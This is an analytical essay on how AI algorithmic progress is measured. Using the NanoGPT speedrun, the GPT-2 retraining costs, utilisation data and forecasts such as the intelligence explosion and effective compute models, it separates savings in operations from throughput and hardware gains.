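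Because the chips are fixed, ranking runs by time is the same as ranking them by chip-hours. The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes, which is 6 chip-hours, or $12 at $2 per chip-hour. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, which is 0.19 chip-hours, or 38 cents. This 31-fold gain in cost efficiency is the product of a gain in operation efficiency and a gain in throughput, but the leaderboard shows only the combined gain.

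According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that time until July, then cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

METR classified the 77 records set by March 2026, with help from an AI coding tool. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the speedrun 1.6x. The first 20 records mostly used imported or adapted techniques, as contestants caught up with published research. A third of the later records came from new inventions.

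These categories do not correspond to the two meanings of algorithmic progress. METR's examples of "shallow" changes include a PyTorch upgrade, which affects only throughput, and a tighter cap on the model's output values, which changes the mathematics. Record 12 is hard to assign to either meaning. Its 30% speedup came from FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing attention patterns, which can save operations by skipping parts of the attention table and can also run the remaining operations faster.

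### Counting steps instead of seconds

A newer track of the competition excludes kernel improvements. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the rules. The model and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The winner is whoever reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two AI agents work on this track for about two weeks. The agents did around 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. If every step requires the same number of operations, operation efficiency improved by a factor of 1.02. A kernel that ran twice as fast would not have changed the score, because the score counts steps rather than time.

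The step count also doesn't reflect the time the optimiser takes. An optimiser that halved the number of steps but doubled the time per step would easily set a record on this track without saving any chip-hours.

On the timed track, where contestants can change more, the number of steps is a poor measure of the number of operations. In July 2026, METR reported on AI agents that tried to improve a recent record. One agent shortened the schedule and gave a larger share of it to the last stage, in which the model attends to longer stretches of text. The model then reached the target in about 60 fewer steps (roughly 4%), but training time fell by only 0.6% to 0.8%. Steps in the last stage were presumably slower because attention takes more operations over longer stretches.

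Other changes by the same agents are easy to classify. Shortening an attention window saved operations and cut the time by about 0.6%. Rewriting the code that feeds data to the chips cut the time by about 0.4% but saved no operations.

Gains this small are hard to measure in seconds, because times vary between machines and between runs. Two older AI models appeared to make progress until METR re-ran their final programs and found no improvement over the starting point. Counting operations avoids this problem, because the same program requires the same operations on any machine.

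### Throughput gains since 2024

In 2026, Hans Gundlach used the speedrun to separate the two kinds of gain. He had AI models read the public logs and estimate how many tokens and operations each record used. The fall in operations closely tracked the fall in time. Everything else, including kernels, compilers and number formats, sped up the runs by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition.

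If the total gain was 31, operations must have fallen about 28-fold. Measured in logarithms, throughput accounts for less than 3% of the progress.

A rough bound supports the general result, although the estimates for individual records may contain errors. The original 45-minute run used about 10 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training a 124-million-parameter model on them takes 7.4 × 10^18 operations, which is 35% of what eight H100s could perform in that time at their 16-bit peak. Perfect utilisation would have made the run 2.9 times faster, and also moving all the arithmetic to 8 bits would have made it 5.7 times faster. The rest of the 31-fold gain, a factor of at least 5, must come from using fewer operations.

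The factor of 1.1 is a net figure. One PyTorch upgrade alone raised speed by 9%, and contestants also wrote custom kernels and moved the model's output layer to 8 bits, so other changes must have lowered throughput and cancelled some of these gains. One likely cause is fixed overhead, since Gundlach notes that the measured time includes warming up kernels and loading data, which take up a larger share of a run as it gets shorter.

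Counting operations can also understate how much kernels contribute to gains. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, describes a related project, nanochat, in which three out of every four layers attend only to nearby tokens. This reduces the number of operations, but he adds that it is efficient because the FlashAttention 3 kernel supports such windows. Without a suitable kernel, the model might use fewer operations without running faster, as happened with many approximate attention methods.

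The speedrun also leaves unusually little room for throughput gains. Its starting code already used fused kernels, FlashAttention and a compiler. The model fits on a single GPU, and all eight GPUs are in one machine, so contestants avoid most of the communication problems that slow large runs. In the medium track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, Gundlach found a wider gap between the reductions in time and in operations, though the reduction in operations still accounted for most of the progress.

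### The cost of retraining GPT-2

For the period before 2024, Gundlach compared two training runs for the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's original run in 2019 would have cost between $43,000 and $50,000 at rental prices. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained an equivalent model for $672.

Gundlach attributed part of the fall to cheaper hardware and part to fewer operations, and treated the remainder as a gain in throughput from better software:

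remaining gain = old cost ÷ (fall in price per peak operation × fall in operations × new cost)

For hardware, he compared Google's TPU v3, at 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, with an H100 at 1,979 trillion for $3.44. The price per operation fell 11-fold. For operations, he estimated that GPT-2 trained on about 100 billion tokens, by making ten passes over the same text, while Karpathy needed about 30 billion tokens of better text. That is roughly a threefold saving. Dividing $50,000 by 11, by 3 and by $672 gives about 2.25. (Gundlach's main calculation rounds the 11 down to 10, which would give 2.5.)

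The H100 figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second looks wrong because it assumes sparsity, which doubles the chip's usual peak of 989 trillion. The TPU figure doesn't assume sparsity. With sparsity excluded from both, the price per operation fell about 5.5-fold, which doubles the gain attributed to software.

| Assumptions | Remaining gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| Gundlach's: $50,000, 1,979 trillion, ten passes | 2.3 |
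| Original cost of $43,000 | 1.9 |
| H100 peak of 989 trillion | 4.5 |
| $43,000 and 989 trillion | 3.9 |
| Twenty passes instead of ten | 1.1 |
| Twenty passes and $43,000 | 0.97 |
| Twenty passes, $43,000 and 989 trillion | 1.9 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2 made. Gundlach rejects twenty because it can give a gain below 1, which would mean software had become slower. But with the lower H100 peak, twenty passes give a reasonable gain, so this is a weak reason to prefer ten.

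The lower peak also makes the utilisation figures believable. With ten passes over the data, GPT-2 took 9 × 10^20 operations, about 11% of what $43,000 of TPU time could deliver. Karpathy's run took about 3 × 10^20, or 43% of what $672 of H100 time could deliver at the lower peak, which is typical of well-tuned software. At the higher peak of 1,979 trillion, the figure would be about 22%. A gain of 2 to 4.5 between 2019 and 2024 therefore seems more likely than Gundlach's central estimate, though he warns that his price and data estimates could each be off by a factor of four.

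### Why one estimate is 707 and the other 75

METR cites Gundlach's analysis alongside one by Parker Whitfill, who also questioned Ho and colleagues' halving time. Both find that operation efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since the original GPT-2. But Whitfill finds a total gain of 707-fold, compared with about 75-fold in Gundlach's analysis.

A gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years. Dividing each total by these factors gives an implied throughput gain of 17 to 26 times for Whitfill and about 2 to 3 times for Gundlach, so the disagreement is almost entirely about throughput.

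According to METR, Whitfill measured the speedup in training time on fixed hardware and included gains from FlashAttention and the 16-bit BF16 format. The result depends on how slowly the 2019 recipe would run on today's chips, which in turn depends heavily on the number format. An H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 67 trillion operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. If the old recipe ran in 32 bits, switching to 16 could account for most of Whitfill's throughput gain.

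Gundlach's 75-fold figure is the reduction in cost after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It is close to the product of his estimates for operations (about 30), throughput up to 2024 (2.25) and throughput since then (1.1). His hardware factor compares both chips' peak speeds in short formats, so the advantage of short formats over 32-bit arithmetic doesn't count as a software gain. With an original cost of $43,000, correcting the H100's peak speed would raise his total to roughly 130, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

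The shared annual rate spreads the speedrun's 31-fold gain over seven years, although contestants achieved it in under two, which would normally mean more than sixfold a year. The speedrun started in 2024 from a model much like the one OpenAI had designed in 2019, and contestants then applied several years of published research within months. The seven-year rate therefore gives a better idea of how fast the ideas arrived. It still describes only improvements on fixed data, since all contestants use the same text.

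### From $43,000 to $73

Karpathy's nanochat project gives a figure for all kinds of progress combined. The original GPT-2 run used 32 TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for $73. He held capability fixed instead of loss, and measured it by the average score on 22 benchmarks. The cost fell about 590-fold, or 2.5-fold per year. Later improvements to nanochat reduced the run to about two hours and $48.

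Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed, but the earlier figures allow a rough split. At his price of $3 per chip-hour, an H100 offers 6.3 times as many peak operations per dollar as the TPU did. If nanochat achieved 40% utilisation and GPT-2 achieved 11%, utilisation contributed a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of about 26 would then come from using fewer operations, including those saved by better data.

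| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | 26 | 51% |
| Cheaper peak operations | 6.3 | 29% |
| Higher utilisation | 3.6 | 20% |
| All three | 590 | 100% |

On these assumptions, attributing the whole fall in cost to better learning methods would overstate the saving in operations by a factor of 23. The split is approximate. For example, if GPT-2 made twenty passes over its data, the factor for operations doubles to 52 and the factor for utilisation halves to 1.8.

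Both figures come from small models, which also limits how far they generalise. Most of nanochat's optimisations came from the speedrun, but Karpathy found that some speedrun techniques did not work in his project. He also warns that settings tuned on small models often fail to transfer to larger ones.

### The argument for a ceiling

Throughput gains may have been small because there is a limit to how large they can get. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes grants that engineers can raise throughput perhaps 20-fold over a hastily written first version by improving kernels, number formats and the division of work among chips. But he denies that they can keep raising it tenfold every two years, which would amount to a thousandfold gain in six.

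His first premise is that utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A team that already gets 40% of its chips' peak speed can raise its utilisation by a factor of 2.5 at most.

The second premise is that a number cannot have fewer than one bit. Moving from 16 bits to 1 would make arithmetic 16 times faster if speed rose in proportion as numbers got shorter. Combined with perfect utilisation, this limits the total speedup to 40 times. A team improving tenfold every two years would reach that limit in a little over three years.

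In practice the limit is lower. An H100 has no circuits for fast 4-bit arithmetic, so a team using 16 bits at 40% utilisation could gain at most a factor of 5 on that chip, by moving everything to 8 bits and reaching full utilisation. Rounding errors also spoil training well before the format reaches one bit. Even when training in 4 bits, NVIDIA keeps the most sensitive layers in a format with more bits.

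The conclusion holds if the chip and training setup stay the same. The number of operations has no comparably obvious limit, because nobody knows how few could produce a given loss. Gundlach expects speedrun progress to run out eventually, but thinks the number of operations needed could first fall by several more orders of magnitude, especially if contestants are allowed to change the architecture more freely.

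### Utilisation in large training runs

A reply to an earlier version of Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that a 20-fold gain is far too high, even as a one-off. The published utilisation figures it lists from 2019 to 2025 differ by less than a factor of two, from 30% for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM on a single GPU to 55% for MegaScale on about 12,000 GPUs.

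The table combines that list with estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with the figures that other developers have reported.

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (estimate, assuming ten passes) | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 11% |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3 (estimate) | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 20% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
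| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% of the 16-bit peak |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 1,024 H100s | 41% |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | A100s | 21% in pretraining |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | Power-capped supercomputer | 20–33% |

There is no upward trend after 2022, and both of the 2026 runs are below PaLM. They come from smaller developers, so they are weak evidence about the leading companies. But the claim of less than a twofold change depends on where the list begins. Megatron-LM was already carefully optimised, and its 30% comes from a single GPU that did not communicate with others. The rise to MegaScale is 2.8-fold if the list begins with GPT-3, and fivefold if it begins with the estimate for GPT-2.

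The reply also notes that when optimisations are combined, the time saved by each adds up, but their speedups do not multiply. If attention took 30% of the original time, a kernel that made it three times faster would make the whole run 1.25 times as fast. A second kernel that made another 30% of the work three times faster would raise this to 1.67. Many of the optimisations Byrnes had in mind apply only to running finished models.

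### New chips reopen the work

Byrnes accepted that utilisation had stayed roughly flat, but in his revised post he explains how that can hide a lot of engineering. Faster chips and larger clusters both make it harder to keep every chip busy, so software has to improve just to keep utilisation steady. He compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. An outside observer would see the same percentage every year and conclude that software had not improved.

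The growth in peak speeds suggests how much work this could involve. Suppose a team gets 40% utilisation on A100s, or 125 trillion operations per second per chip. If it moved to H100s and its software ran no faster, utilisation would drop to 13%, and getting back to 40% would take a 3.2-fold improvement. Moving to the GB200 would require another 2.5-fold improvement. Over both generations, engineers would have made their software eight times faster than it would otherwise have been, while utilisation stayed at 40%.

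Eight is probably an exaggeration, since old software usually benefits somewhat from a new chip without changes. But new chips do require new kernels. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) describes tuning kernels for the latest NVIDIA hardware, where special instructions ensure that data has arrived before the chip's matrix circuits use it. Two of these instructions slowed one matrix-multiplication kernel by 20 to 30 trillion operations per second, about 1% of a GB200's 16-bit peak, so the engineers investigated whether they could do without them. Closing a large gap in utilisation can take many small improvements like this.

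One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that this makes hardware progress and software progress very hard to separate. A faster chip delivers its extra speed only after someone has rewritten the software, and the rewriting achieves nothing without the chip. Crediting the entire gain to hardware, as a flat utilisation figure suggests, leaves out the work of rewriting the software.

This makes flat utilisation weaker evidence that software hardly matters. But however often the engineers in the example caught up with a new chip, they still could never exceed its peak speed. If chips stopped improving, throughput gains would end soon afterwards.

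Utilisation figures also don't show the work needed to keep larger clusters efficient. Llama 4 ran on twice as many H100s as Llama 3.1 at about the same utilisation, although adding chips usually means more time spent waiting for data. Gundlach suggests that this explains why companies invest so heavily in throughput despite its small role in the speedrun. Much of the work makes it practical to train very large models, which isn't necessary for a model with 124 million parameters.

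Results are also a poor guide to effort in the speedrun. Contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One reported spending 40 hours on a change that an AI model, judging mainly from the code, estimated at about 7 hours.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Most of the disagreement about throughput comes from comparing modern software with different starting points.

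| Starting point | Compared with | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Well-optimised speedrun code, 2024 | Speedrun record, 2026 | 1.1 (Gundlach) |
| Megatron-LM on one GPU, 2019 | MegaScale, 2024 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 run, 2019 | Karpathy's replication, 2024 | 2.25 (Gundlach), or 2 to 4.5 with the lower H100 peak |
| Software after the first months of tuning | The same setup, fully tuned | About 3 (Byrnes) |
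| A hasty first version | The same setup, fully tuned | About 20 (Byrnes) |
| The 2019 recipe on fixed hardware | Current methods | 17 to 26 (implied by Whitfill's total) |

Byrnes offers his two figures as illustrations and did not measure them, so their agreement with the other estimates is only suggestive. The pattern is still plausible, because a team that writes its own training code, or runs old code on a new chip, may have a factor of 20 to gain, while a leading company that already gets 40% of peak speed has much less to gain, at least until its next chips arrive.

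For small models trained since 2019, using fewer operations accounts for a roughly 27- to 41-fold gain, larger than nearly every throughput figure in the table. Operation efficiency is therefore a reasonable guide to progress on a fixed chip when the software was already good. It is a much worse guide to training cost, because cheaper hardware and higher utilisation together did almost as much to lower Karpathy's cost to $73 as the saving in operations did.

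## How forecasts and effective-compute estimates move between the meanings

Forecasters usually take a yearly rate of efficiency gains from someone else's research and multiply it by the expected growth in computing. The resulting forecast depends on whether that rate describes operations, chip-hours or dollars, and several influential texts define the rate one way and measure it another.

### Prices as a measure of operations

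Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly finished models are becoming cheaper to run. Their data are prices, but they present their final figure as a roughly threefold yearly reduction in the operations needed for a given problem, which is operation efficiency applied to running a model instead of training it.

For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest advertised price per token, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to October 2025. This gives the price of the whole test, so a reasoning model that is cheap per token but writes very long answers does not look cheap. They then fitted this equation:

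log(price of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, and c gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since customers would have little reason to choose the others.

The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models, where competition limits profit margins. After dividing out the yearly improvement in chips, the remaining fall was 3.22-fold a year.

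But a fall in price can come from four sources:

fall in price = fall in operations per test × throughput gained through software × fall in chip cost per operation × fall in profit margin

Dividing by the improvement in chips removes only the third. The remaining 3.22 also includes faster kernels, shorter number formats and better batching. In batching, a seller processes many customers' requests together so that the chip fetches each parameter from memory once for all of them. Elsewhere, *The Price of Progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to mean any technical progress outside hardware, which fits the measurement better.

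Price changes for a single model show the problem most clearly. Before the best models were selected, the GPQA Diamond data contained 138 prices for 93 models, so about a third were new prices for a model already in the data. Most of these must be for open-weight models, because companies almost never changed the price of a proprietary one. When a seller halves the price of an unchanged model, running the test still takes the same number of operations. The saving has to come from higher throughput, better or cheaper chips, or lower margins, but any part of it beyond the chip trend counts as algorithmic progress.

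The figure of 3.22 depends on other choices too. *The Price of Progress* treats the chip trend as a 30% yearly fall in cost, so it divides by 1.43. The Epoch AI analysis it cites found a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, and dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.54. If the sample includes every open-weight model and not just the best ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the improvement in chips, so algorithms would appear to have got slightly worse. The rate also varies with the score. For open and proprietary models together, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

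### An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, gave this price-based rate the most weight in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers, an outcome he calls a software intelligence explosion.

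His model sets two conditions. The share of research tasks that AI can do has to grow fast enough, and so does the amount of work AI does per unit of compute. The second condition is about efficiency:

efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency ÷ yearly growth in research effort

Progress speeds up only if the returns to research effort exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI labour that the same compute can supply. This gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the returns are below 1, progress slows down.

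Tadepalli estimates that research effort grows at 0.86 a year, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies. These rates are natural logarithms, so 0.86 means growth by a factor of about 2.4, and the price-based gain, a factor of 3.22, becomes 1.17. He averages four estimates for efficiency. The last column shows the returns that each estimate would give on its own.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly rate | Weight | Returns |
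|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open-weight models, adjusted for better chips | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training operations for a given loss | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Epoch AI, image classifiers | Training operations for a given accuracy | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent gains only | Training operations for a given loss | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
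| Weighted average | | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

The lowest rate comes from the research on LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on larger training runs. Tadepalli's figure leaves those gains out, which is reasonable in a model with fixed compute, where training runs may not be able to grow.

On average, the returns are just above the threshold. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

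His model assumes a fixed stock of physical compute on which copies of an AI researcher run, so it needs the second meaning of algorithmic progress, measured in chip-hours. That measure should include throughput, because a faster kernel lets the same chips run more copies. It should exclude falling chip prices, because the model has no chip purchases. The price-based estimate is therefore closer to what the model needs than its stated definition suggests, provided margins did not change much. The other three estimates leave out throughput, although Tadepalli considers their direct measurement of operations a strength.

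Adding throughput growth to the three estimates based on operations would make the inputs consistent, as would treating "compute" as operations and subtracting throughput growth from the price-based estimate.

| Yearly growth in throughput | Returns, counting chip-hours | Returns, counting operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 15% | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| 35% | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 0.83 |

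The first row is roughly the rate that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports for the NanoGPT speedrun since 2024. The next two rows correspond to gains of 2 and 4.5 over the five years between GPT-2 and Karpathy's 2024 replication. The last row corresponds to the lower figure implied by Whitfill's estimate. All the rows describe training. Throughput may have grown faster when running models, where utilisation is usually lower.

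Growth of 12% a year is enough to lower the operations column to 1. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the published simulation runs. With the same spread of inputs, it would hold in roughly 73% of runs at returns of 1.30 and 33% at returns of 0.83.

Over a long period, the operations column may be the better guide even with fixed chips. Tadepalli's condition concerns acceleration that continues indefinitely, and throughput cannot rise indefinitely on the same hardware, so throughput gains could help start an explosion but could not sustain it. A team using H100s in 16 bits at 40% utilisation could still raise throughput by a factor of 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.6, which is less than two years of progress at the baseline rate of 0.92 a year.

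The price-based rate may also include savings that developers get by training a small model for longer than usual so that it costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running a model requires 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With no new chips, that extra training would compete with the AI researchers for the same machines.

The choice of sources matters more than any of these corrections, since the four estimates give returns from 0.10 to 1.36. The other condition is less sensitive to the choice of sources. It depends on how much of the recent growth in AI's abilities came from software rather than larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% to software, which gives returns of 3.45. Using Ho and colleagues' rate instead would lower the share to 40% and the returns to about 3.0, still far above 1.

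### Amodei's compute multipliers

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, uses a broader definition, but it is not clear how much of it his number covers. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* measures efficiency in dollars, describing a twofold "compute multiplier" as an innovation that lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation could be a change to the Transformer or a more efficient way of running a model on its hardware. He adds, "New generations of hardware also have the same effect."

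He then cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months. He notes that this estimate leaves out efficiency and hardware, and guesses that the number is now about 4. The new figure therefore seems to include both, and he later calls it the historical trend in the cost curve. But he also thinks algorithmic progress has sped up a lot since 2020, so he could mean that the rate has reached 4 even without efficiency and hardware.

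If the figure of 4 includes all gains, from hardware as well as software, dividing by 1.3 for better chips leaves about 3.1 for software. Removing throughput growth of 15% to 35% a year leaves 2.3 to 2.7 for operation efficiency. A forecaster who used 4 as the rate of improvement in operation efficiency would then overstate that rate by about half or more.

Amodei himself used the figure of 4 times a year to compare costs. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train DeepSeek-V3. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, at a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, costs would have fallen three- to fourfold between the two models. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind the American models, so even an eightfold lower cost would have been on trend.

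Dollars are the right unit for that argument, but the hardware part of the trend may not apply. DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100. If its American competitors used H100s, newer chips did not contribute to the difference. At a rate of 3.1 times a year, costs would have fallen by a factor of 2.3 to 3.1, and the saving expected from the trend would have been at most about sixfold.

### What other forecasters count

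People were already citing price cuts as evidence of algorithmic progress before these estimates. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay on the future of AI, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency, defined as reductions in the compute needed for the same performance, was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Some of his evidence came from training compute, but he also cited GPT-4o's launch prices, which were a sixth of the original GPT-4's for input and a quarter for output.

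Aschenbrenner acknowledged that prices partly reflect techniques that only help with running models, but he argued that many improvements help with training too. For example, a model with fewer parameters takes fewer operations both to train and to run. OpenAI could also have cut prices by accepting a lower margin or running the model on better chips, neither of which would have made training more efficient.

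The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a definition based on training. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how earlier forecasting models multiplied software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. The group's own model also uses effective compute, and estimates how much would be needed to automate coding by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

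If training compute means the operations that chips actually perform, it already includes the gains from better kernels, and software efficiency should include only savings in operations. If it means the chips' peak capacity, software efficiency must also include throughput gains, or the forecast omits them. The choice of definition affects the result considerably, because software accounts for most of the progress in most of the group's simulations.

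*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes that informed an update to the AI 2027 forecast, mixes the two kinds of evidence. Under the heading of compute efficiency at fixed performance, it lists Ho and colleagues' estimate, which it gives as 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, alongside Epoch AI's trends in the cost of running models, which also include the effects of chips, throughput and margins. Averaging the two gives a rate that measures neither operation efficiency nor cost efficiency.

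METR's speedrun research (2026) is more consistent. It measured progress in training time on fixed chips, so a faster kernel and a better optimiser count equally if they save the same amount of time.

METR also uses this time to compare AI agents with human researchers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) explains the "expenditure horizon", the amount someone can spend on an AI agent before human labour becomes a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in the speedrun. The six AI models METR tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. An agent gets the same credit for a 1% saving whether it comes from the learning method or the code that runs it, which suits a company deciding whether the agent is worth its price.

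Inferring AI's contribution to AI research from general capabilities is harder. METR notes that a faster rise in time horizons or benchmark scores is not enough to determine that contribution, because other contributions to the rise must be estimated separately.

| Source | How it defines progress | What it uses as evidence | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Fewer operations | Prices, adjusted for better chips | No |
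| Tadepalli | More work per unit of compute | Prices and training operations | Partly |
| Amodei | Lower cost, including better chips | His own guess, starting from an estimate in operations | Probably |
| Aschenbrenner | Less compute for the same performance | Training compute and price cuts | Partly |
| AI Futures Project | Software efficiency, multiplied by training compute | Training compute and running costs | Partly |
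| METR's speedrun analysis | Less training time on fixed chips | Training time | Yes |

### Three rates that seem to agree

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that three well-known rates describe "three totally different stories", even though the numbers are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for training halves every 8 months. Amodei's figure of 4 times a year is equivalent to a halving every 6 months, and the figure of 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress* is equivalent to a halving every 7½ months.

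He thinks the first mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs as training runs got larger. He suspects the second includes throughput gains that should be counted as growth in compute. The third concerns running models, and he attributes it mainly to distillation.

A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single jump rather than a continuing trend, because once every small model comes from a large one, small models improve only as fast as large ones do. Byrnes answered with an example. One developer distils an older large model into a model with 100 billion parameters. Later, another distils a better large model into one with 40 billion parameters, and the two small models score the same. The second needs only 40% as many operations per token to run. Users benefit, but the gain came from having a better model to copy, and the cost of training that model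 appears in the price trend only if the seller passes it on.

The best reply to Byrnes comes from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. He argues that estimates based on different approaches all suggest that several-fold progress per year is possible. He doubts that this is a coincidence, though he grants that the approaches share many weaknesses. He also gives an example that does not depend on a statistical model of the whole field. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

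This supports the claim that progress in training has been fast, but it is weaker support for a particular rate, since the error bars on the estimates Ho collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho also counts Amodei's figure as corroboration, although Amodei was writing about cost and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines such gains as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Converting Amodei's 4 to operations, under the broad reading, gives 2.3 to 2.7, which happens to agree even better with Ho and colleagues' 2.7.

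The third rate is harder to reconcile with the first. *The Price of Progress* uses a rough rule that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold in a year, the model should become about 1.6 times smaller, and generating each token should take about 1.6 times fewer operations. A 3.2-fold fall in the adjusted price leaves a factor of about 2, which could come from distillation, longer training of small models, better throughput and lower profit margins. Equal rates would be surprising if training efficiency were the only cause of both.

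Byrnes's criticism of Amodei is less well supported. He points out that a fourfold gain every year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold, which he finds impossible to believe for Transformers alone. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4 only as a guess at the current rate. Byrnes accepted the correction but still reads the essay as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold, partly because it mentions occasional tenfold multipliers. Amodei also compared costs with costs, so his broad definition would lead to double counting only if someone multiplied his rate by a measure of compute that already included the same gains.

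### Counting throughput twice

Byrnes gives an example of how the same work could be counted twice. A company trains at 60% utilisation, then doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%. Its engineers write better software and get it back to 60%. Each chip is now 1.5 times as productive as it would otherwise have been, and the engineers could reasonably call this a compute multiplier of 1.5. But the company performs only twice as many operations as before, because it has twice as many chips running at the original utilisation. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 would count the engineers' work once as algorithmic progress and again as compute.

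In his other example, a company buys chips with fast circuits for a shorter number format, and its staff work out how to train in that format, lowering the price by a factor of 1.3. The staff may see this as software progress, while an outside analyst sees chips with more peak operations per dollar. If a forecast includes both, it counts the gain twice.

Forecasts often start with the amount of money invested. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an older forecasting tool, lets users set the investment in training, the price performance of hardware and the rate of algorithmic progress. Investment and price performance together determine how many operations a developer can buy, and algorithmic progress converts those operations into effective compute. A forecast of this kind needs to either treat throughput as a separate factor or make clear which of the other factors includes it.

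Suppose that each year spending on training doubles, chips offer 1.3 times as many peak operations per dollar, software raises throughput by a factor of 1.5, and better learning methods halve the operations needed. Effective compute grows by

2 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 7.8 times a year

A forecaster can arrive at 7.8 in several ways, as long as the measure of compute and the measure of efficiency fit together.

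| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed: 3.9 | In operations: 2 | 7.8 | 3,700 |
| Peak operations bought: 2.6 | In chip-hours: 3 | 7.8 | 3,700 |
| Dollars spent: 2 | In dollars: 3.9 | 7.8 | 3,700 |
| Peak operations bought: 2.6 | In operations: 2 | 5.2 | 730 |
| Operations performed: 3.9 | In chip-hours: 3 | 11.7 | 18,700 |
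| Operations performed: 3.9 | In dollars: 3.9 | 15.2 | 53,500 |

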